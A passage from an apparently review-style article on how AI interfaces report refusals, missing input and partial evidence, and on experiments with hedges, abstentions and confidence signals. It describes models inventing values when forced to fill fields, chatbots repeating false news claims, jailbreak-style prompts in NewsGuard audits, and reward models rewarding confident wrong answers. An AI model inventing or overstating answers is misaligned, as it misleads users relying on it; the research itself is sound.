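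MCP tools could already ask users questions, but *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026), the proposal behind the change, reported that use of this feature was very low or blocked for many remote tools. The tool had to hold a connection open and keep track of the task while it waited for an answer, which might take days or never come. Under the new design, the tool can send its notes with the question, and the application returns them with the answer. This removes a technical obstacle to asking, but tools still have to detect when they need something.

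An MCP result marked "complete" may still rest on partial evidence. The label means the request finished successfully, so a search tool that covered three of five folders could use it. Applications must also treat an unlabelled result from an older tool as complete. Roth and colleagues let extensions add further result types, so developers could create one for partial results. However, an application that didn't recognise that type should reject the response as invalid.

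In the contracts example, the question comes from the tool, not the model. The Agent Client Protocol adapts MCP's format so that an agent can question the user directly. The application must identify which agent is asking and give the user clear ways to decline or cancel.

### Four events and their codes

Policy refusals, cut-offs, missing input and partial evidence are different events. A system that is missing input waits for the user to provide it, while a system with partial evidence answers anyway. The table shows what each standard records.

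| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy refusal | Refusal field, content filter or policy error | "Refusal", usually with a category | "Rejected", shared with "can't" | No result type |
| Output cut short | "Incomplete", with a reason | Length limit, full context window or pause | No specific state | No result type |
| Missing input | Errors for some missing files | No specific code | "Input required" or "authentication required" | "Input required" |
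| Partial evidence | None | None | None | None |

Developers can fill some of these gaps themselves, for example by giving Claude a tool for asking the user a question. When Claude calls this tool, the stop reason is "tool use", the same as for a calculator tool, so the program has to check which tool Claude called.

The refusal codes also cover only a few of the reasons a model might not comply with a request. *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the CoCoNot test, sorts these reasons into five categories: incomplete requests, such as those with a false premise; unsupported requests, which exceed the system's abilities; indeterminate requests, which have no agreed answer; "humanizing" requests, which treat the system as a person with experiences; and unsafe requests. OpenAI's refusal field covers only unsafe requests. Anthropic's code also mainly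 covers unsafe requests, although some of its categories protect the company's commercial interests.

CoCoNot classifies requests, which limits its use when a system can reach only part of the evidence. A request can be clear, safe and within the system's abilities, but the answer will still be incomplete if two of the folders it depends on are locked.

### A response format that reports gaps

Here is an invented format that a developer could use to report partial evidence on the manager's question.

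```json
{
  "gaps": [
    {
      "reason": "access_denied",
      "missing_item": "folders 4 and 5",
      "affected_claim": "no other supplier is in breach",
      "next_step": "ask the contracts team for access"
    }
  ],
  "answer": ["Alder", "Birch"],
  "status": "partial"
}
```

Systems should choose the reason for an incomplete answer from a fixed list, with separate codes for a locked file, an unclear question, unfinished work, missing knowledge and a policy restriction. Software could then request access to a locked file or ask the manager to clarify an unclear question.

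The program that opens the folders can fill in some fields instead of the model. When a folder returns an error, the program can record the reason and the missing item, even if the model ignores the error. It can also set the status to "partial" whenever the list of gaps isn't empty. The model would still have to work out which claims a locked folder affects, because that takes judgement.

The gaps come before the answer so that the model can take them into account when it writes the answer. This works because OpenAI's models write fields in the order in which the developer lists them. The certificates that Min and colleagues tested also put the scope of the evidence before the conclusion.

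### Required fields with no "unknown"

A badly designed output format can cause false answers. Suppose a company uses a model to extract details from contracts into a database, and gives it a schema that lists the fields and the kinds of value each one accepts. OpenAI's strict mode ensures that the output matches the schema and requires the model to fill every field. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, which can lead to hallucinations if the input is unrelated to it.

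In one of OpenAI's examples, a model extracts an event's name, date and participants from a sentence saying that Alice and Bob are going to a science fair on Friday. If the sentence hadn't mentioned a day, the model would still have had to fill in the date field, but that field accepts any text, so it could have written "not stated". A number field is riskier, because a 0 could be mistaken for a real figure. A true-or-false field has no value for missing information. If the manager's schema had a true-or-false field for whether each supplier was in breach, Cedar would probably get "false", because the schema would have imposed a closed-world assumption.

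OpenAI's solution is to let a field be null when it has no value. OpenAI also suggests telling the model to return empty values, or a specific sentence, when the input doesn't suit the task. If a contract's end date can't be found, null is much better than an invented date, but it doesn't show whether the contract has no end date or is missing a page. A reason code can record which of these applies.

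Researchers could measure how much a field that forces an answer leads a model to invent one by running the same model on the same contracts with and without a null option. Suppose 40 of 200 contracts have no end date. The first version of the end-date field accepts only dates, and the second also accepts null. The numbers below are invented.

| Result | Date only | Date or null |
|---|---|---|
| Output matches the schema | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
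| Invents a date where there is none | 40 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Returns null where there is a date | 0 of 160 | 8 of 160 |
| Gives the right reason for a correct null | Not possible | 24 of 30 |

Both versions score perfectly for valid format, so that score doesn't measure how often the model invents dates. When it can return null, the model finds 30 of the 40 missing dates (75% recall). Eight of its 38 nulls are false alarms, so its precision is 79%. It gives the right reason for 24 of the 30 missing dates it finds. As in other tests of gap reporting, the false alarms show up only because the set includes contracts with nothing missing.

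### How often Claude Code stops to ask

A system that can signal a gap may not use that ability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

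Anthropic also sampled 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions to find the most common reasons for each.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
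| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The second, third and fourth reasons for stopping all involve something the agent lacked, and together account for 46% of stops. A request for credentials is the closest match to the manager's locked folders.

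These are shares of the times Claude Code stopped, so they don't show how often it should have stopped. HIL-BENCH can measure that because its designers planted every gap. Nobody has counted the gaps in real sessions. The nearest substitute is the 32% of interruptions in which users supplied context or corrections. Some of these probably filled gaps the agent should have asked about, but others corrected ordinary mistakes or added details it had no reason to think were missing.

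The increase in questions on complex tasks is consistent with an agent that asks when it is unsure, but it could also arise because longer tasks offer more occasions to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the results. Claude itself classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand.

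The study also found that, among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, these changes are consistent with the agent having improved. The fall in interventions alone could have meant that staff were checking less.

### How often chatbots decline questions about the news

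NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims in the news. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard writes three prompts for each of ten false claims: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt that tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. With ten chatbots, this makes 300 replies. Each reply repeats the claim, debunks it or gives no real response.

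NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025, and its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives figures for July 2025. The August debunking rates and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated the claim | No response | Debunked | Share of actual answers that repeated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
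| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Between NewsGuard's two August audits, non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, which NewsGuard attributes to web search leading chatbots to answer questions they would previously have declined. False claims rose by 17 points and debunkings by 14, so slightly under half of the additional answers were right. Under the answer-or-abstain rule, answering more would have been worthwhile only at a threshold below about 0.45, and the threshold for questions about false news stories should probably be higher.

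The July 2025 audit suggests the opposite. Non-responses were 26 points lower than in August 2024, while debunkings were 24 points higher and false claims only 2 points higher. This looks much more like better knowledge than guessing. The two 2025 audits were only a month apart, so much of the difference between them may come from the particular claims tested. Each audit tests ten claims, so one that fooled every chatbot under all three prompts would add 10 points to the false-claim rate.

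The choice of headline figure also matters. NewsGuard also publishes a "fail rate", which adds non-responses to false claims. This rate was 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July. It fell from 49% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, even though the chatbots' false-claim rate nearly doubled. Yet NewsGuard (2025) elsewhere describes non-response as "caution". We can't tell from the number of non-responses alone whether they should be called failures or caution, because some may have been abstentions and others refusals under a company's policy on news or elections.

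The prompts also differ from ordinary use, since every one concerns a false claim and a third are deliberate attempts at manipulation. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covers a broader sample. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found that the assistants declined only about 0.5% of questions, while 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The assistants probably should have declined more often, but many of the problems involved missing or misleading sources, which call for better citations rather than refusals.

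NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed to challenge false narratives less often than search engines did, but it used different standards for the two. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false claim or left a question's false premise unchallenged, while a search engine failed only if the relevant links on its first page offered nothing but false information. The test doesn't measure how often chatbots abstain, but it suggests that a person who gets no answer from a chatbot may turn to a source that does worse.

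### The decline of medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models' replies included a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the model is not a doctor. The study tested models from successive years on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. On the written questions, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 0.97% for those from 2025. On the images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

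Some of this decline may reflect greater accuracy, since a model that reads X-rays better has less to warn about. But a standard disclaimer is a poor signal of incompleteness. "I am not a doctor" doesn't tell a patient that the X-ray cuts off part of the lung. If a model replaced the disclaimer with specific warnings about problems like this, a count of disclaimers would also miss them.

To tell whether a falling rate reflects better knowledge or more guessing, researchers need to put the same questions to the old and new models and count right, wrong and declined answers separately, as AA-Omniscience does. If most of the new model's answers to questions the old one declined are right, it has improved; if most are wrong, it is guessing. To check whether a specific warning identifies the right problem, researchers also need cases with a known gap, such as a cropped X-ray alongside the full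 image.

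## Experiments with readers: what people do with the signal

Usage logs record what people type next but little about what they believe or decide, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out. To find out whether a warning helps, researchers show people the same answers with and without it and compare their decisions. The same paper distinguishes trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, a choice to act on its advice. Reliance is appropriate when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A warning can lower trust without making reliance more appropriate.

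### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these groups saw answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). Everyone could search the web.

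First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the accuracy of people's final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Participants without AI got 74.2% right, and nearly all of them searched the web. The table shows how often people answered correctly when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Group and type of answer | AI right | AI wrong |
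|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether an answer was wrong. Hedging still helped, partly because people in the first-person group also caught more of the wrong answers that had no hedge. They seem to have become more careful in general.

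In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, hedging at random improves average accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. These thresholds are rough because the accuracy breakdowns come from an exploratory analysis.

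Small changes in wording can also affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on answers introduced by "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time.

### Lower trust or better judgement

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. Suppose also that readers can judge an answer only by whether it has a warning, and that they accept 90% of answers without one and 30% of answers with one.

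| Warnings | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 27 | 70% |
| On every answer | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| On 20 wrong and 10 right answers | 57 | 15 | 79% |

With the blanket warning, readers accept 18 fewer wrong answers but also 42 fewer right ones. If an experiment reported only how many fewer wrong answers readers accepted, the blanket warning would look like the best of the three.

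In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell right AI answers from wrong ones. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own confidence scores, which participants didn't see, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about errors that the text didn't convey.

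The researchers then varied the wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of the explanations. People were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, because no participant saw a full set of matched phrases.

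Even in the matched trials, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Participants could use only their own knowledge and the model's reply. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. A warning marks an answer as doubtful but doesn't supply a better one. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web for one, which may explain why their accuracy improved.

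### Well-aimed and badly aimed hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared hedges that were mostly well placed with hedges that were not. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece, and an AI picks one and reports back. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges, took the person's role, and chose whether to accept each move. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

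| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, plus hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
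| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

The researchers used the correct answers to place the hedges in the third row, which no real system could do. Compared with the description alone, those hedges led people to reject about 13 more wrong moves and two more right ones per 100 moves. The hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty led them to reject about four more wrong moves and seven more right ones. That uncertainty predicted errors no better than chance on these moves.

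Participants thought the AI sounded about equally unsure in both hedged groups (58.5 and 56.6 out of 100), so a survey of how confident the AI seemed would not have distinguished a useful hedge from a harmful one.

The precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones, even though it expressed no doubt. It let people compare the piece the AI had chosen with the piece they had asked for. A gap report could work similarly if the purchasing manager compared "folders 1 to 3" with the five she knows about. However, the experiment measured what people said they would do, and their choices didn't affect the puzzle.

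### Numbers and finer detail

A confidence figure can apply to a whole answer or to its parts. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested both with 192 people and eight medical questions, half of which the AI got wrong. One group saw no uncertainty figures. The others saw either one figure for the whole answer, a diagram with a figure for each reasoning step, or words shaded by uncertainty. People could follow links or search the web before deciding.

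None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% with no significant differences. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. With the diagram, people clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the model's figures were too overconfident to help. The displays looked very different from one another, so the study can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of its presentation.

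The fall in checking is still a warning for designers of gap reports, because a detailed account of doubt may make readers feel that the answer has already been checked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources and explanations similarly made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. Explaining the doubt may also have no effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who read why an AI was uncertain and people who read no explanation were equally confident in their decisions (5.78 out of 7) and reported relying on the AI about as much.

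### Reactions to "I don't know"

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 general-knowledge questions with true answers, false answers and, in four of five groups, a few replies of "I'm unable to answer that question." (The paper calls these refusals, but the reasons given were about missing or conflicting information, so they count as abstentions here.)

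People were most satisfied with true answers, then false answers, then abstentions. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they weren't simply fooled. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction with answers, true or false, was nearly two points higher than with abstentions.

Giving a reason for abstaining helped when abstentions were rare. With two abstentions in 18 questions, a short reason such as "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" raised satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91. With four abstentions, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. The reasons were generic and didn't include what was missing.

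Abstaining didn't make people think the AI's other answers were more accurate. They were right in this experiment, because half of those answers were false in every group. Abstaining also didn't lower people's overall rating of the system, except among those who strongly disliked uncertainty.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) found that people's reaction to abstention depended on how expert they thought they were. The 455 participants made eight financial decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or replied "No advice available" twice. Those whose AI abstained had read that it advises when its input is likely to help. On the last two decisions, where everyone got advice, self-rated experts took it 53.3% of the time if the AI had abstained earlier and 38.2% if it hadn't. Everyone else took it 68.1% and 73.4%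 of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues think abstention spared the experts some of the effort of weighing advice. But when the AI abstained for one group, it advised the other to pick a second good option, even if they had already chosen a good one. Experts may have tired of this particular advice rather than of advice in general. The AI also abstained at random and always gave sound advice, so the study measures willingness to take advice, not the ability to spot bad advice.

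### How a preference for answers can reach training

Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between replies, then use its scores to train the language model. If people prefer a confident false answer to "I don't know", the reward model can learn to score the false answer higher. Nahar and colleagues warn of this, though they didn't train a model on the ratings they collected.

*Relying on the Unreliable* found that human raters marked down hedged replies more than they favoured confident ones, and that reward models had the same bias. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached random confidence scores to replies, and reward models tended to rate replies higher when the attached score was high.

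*One Bias After Another* (2026) says an unbiased reward model should rank plain right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers. All the reward models it tested scored plain wrong answers significantly higher than hedged ones. A correction to the models reduced the bias. Afterwards, they scored plain answers higher on questions where they could pick the right answer and hedged answers higher where they couldn't, so developers can use human preferences without accepting the full bias. These results don't establish how much of the overconfidence in current products comes from reward models, since right-or-wrong grading also encourages it.

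### When errors cost money

Nahar and colleagues' participants lost nothing by accepting a false answer, and people might value abstention more when mistakes have worse consequences. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, offer some support for this, although they studied when people abstain, not when an AI does. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI whose answers were nearly always wrong.

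In the fourth experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Without AI, these stakes raised the share of questions people declined from 32% to 41%. With AI available, the share rose only from 2% to 8%. People with money at stake also consulted the AI less, on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3.

Stakes made people more cautious, but access to the AI reduced their caution by much more. In the third experiment, without stakes, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 30% to 76% and cut their correct answers from 28% to 10%. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. The AI also supplied answers instead of abstaining, so the results don't show whether people with money at stake would prefer an AI that says "I don't know".

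People may accept doubt from an AI system when it is well judged. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) summarises an experiment in which expressing uncertainty appropriately led to more trust, more satisfaction and better task performance than expressing too little or too much confidence.

### Gap reports remain untested with decision-makers

No published controlled experiment appears to have tested structured gap reports on real decision-makers. None of these experiments compares a number, a hedge, an abstention and a statement of what is missing side by side.

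The closest evidence from professionals comes from interviews. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes a research tool for policy and development work that gives reasons when it can't answer. Some users found this useful and took it as a cue to rephrase their question. Another said they would turn to Google if the tool abstained repeatedly. Interviews can show whether people like a signal, but not whether it improves their decisions.

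Researchers could give purchasing managers the same list, Alder and Birch, with one of the four signals or none. In half of the cases, a locked folder would contain evidence against Cedar, and in the other half the list would be complete. Managers could request more files, but this would take time. The researchers would count how often managers found Cedar, how often they requested files they didn't need, and how often they dropped the sound findings about Alder and Birch. Telling managers that a folder is locked gives them somewhere to look, but the results with step-by-step confidence figures are a reason not to assume that they would look there.
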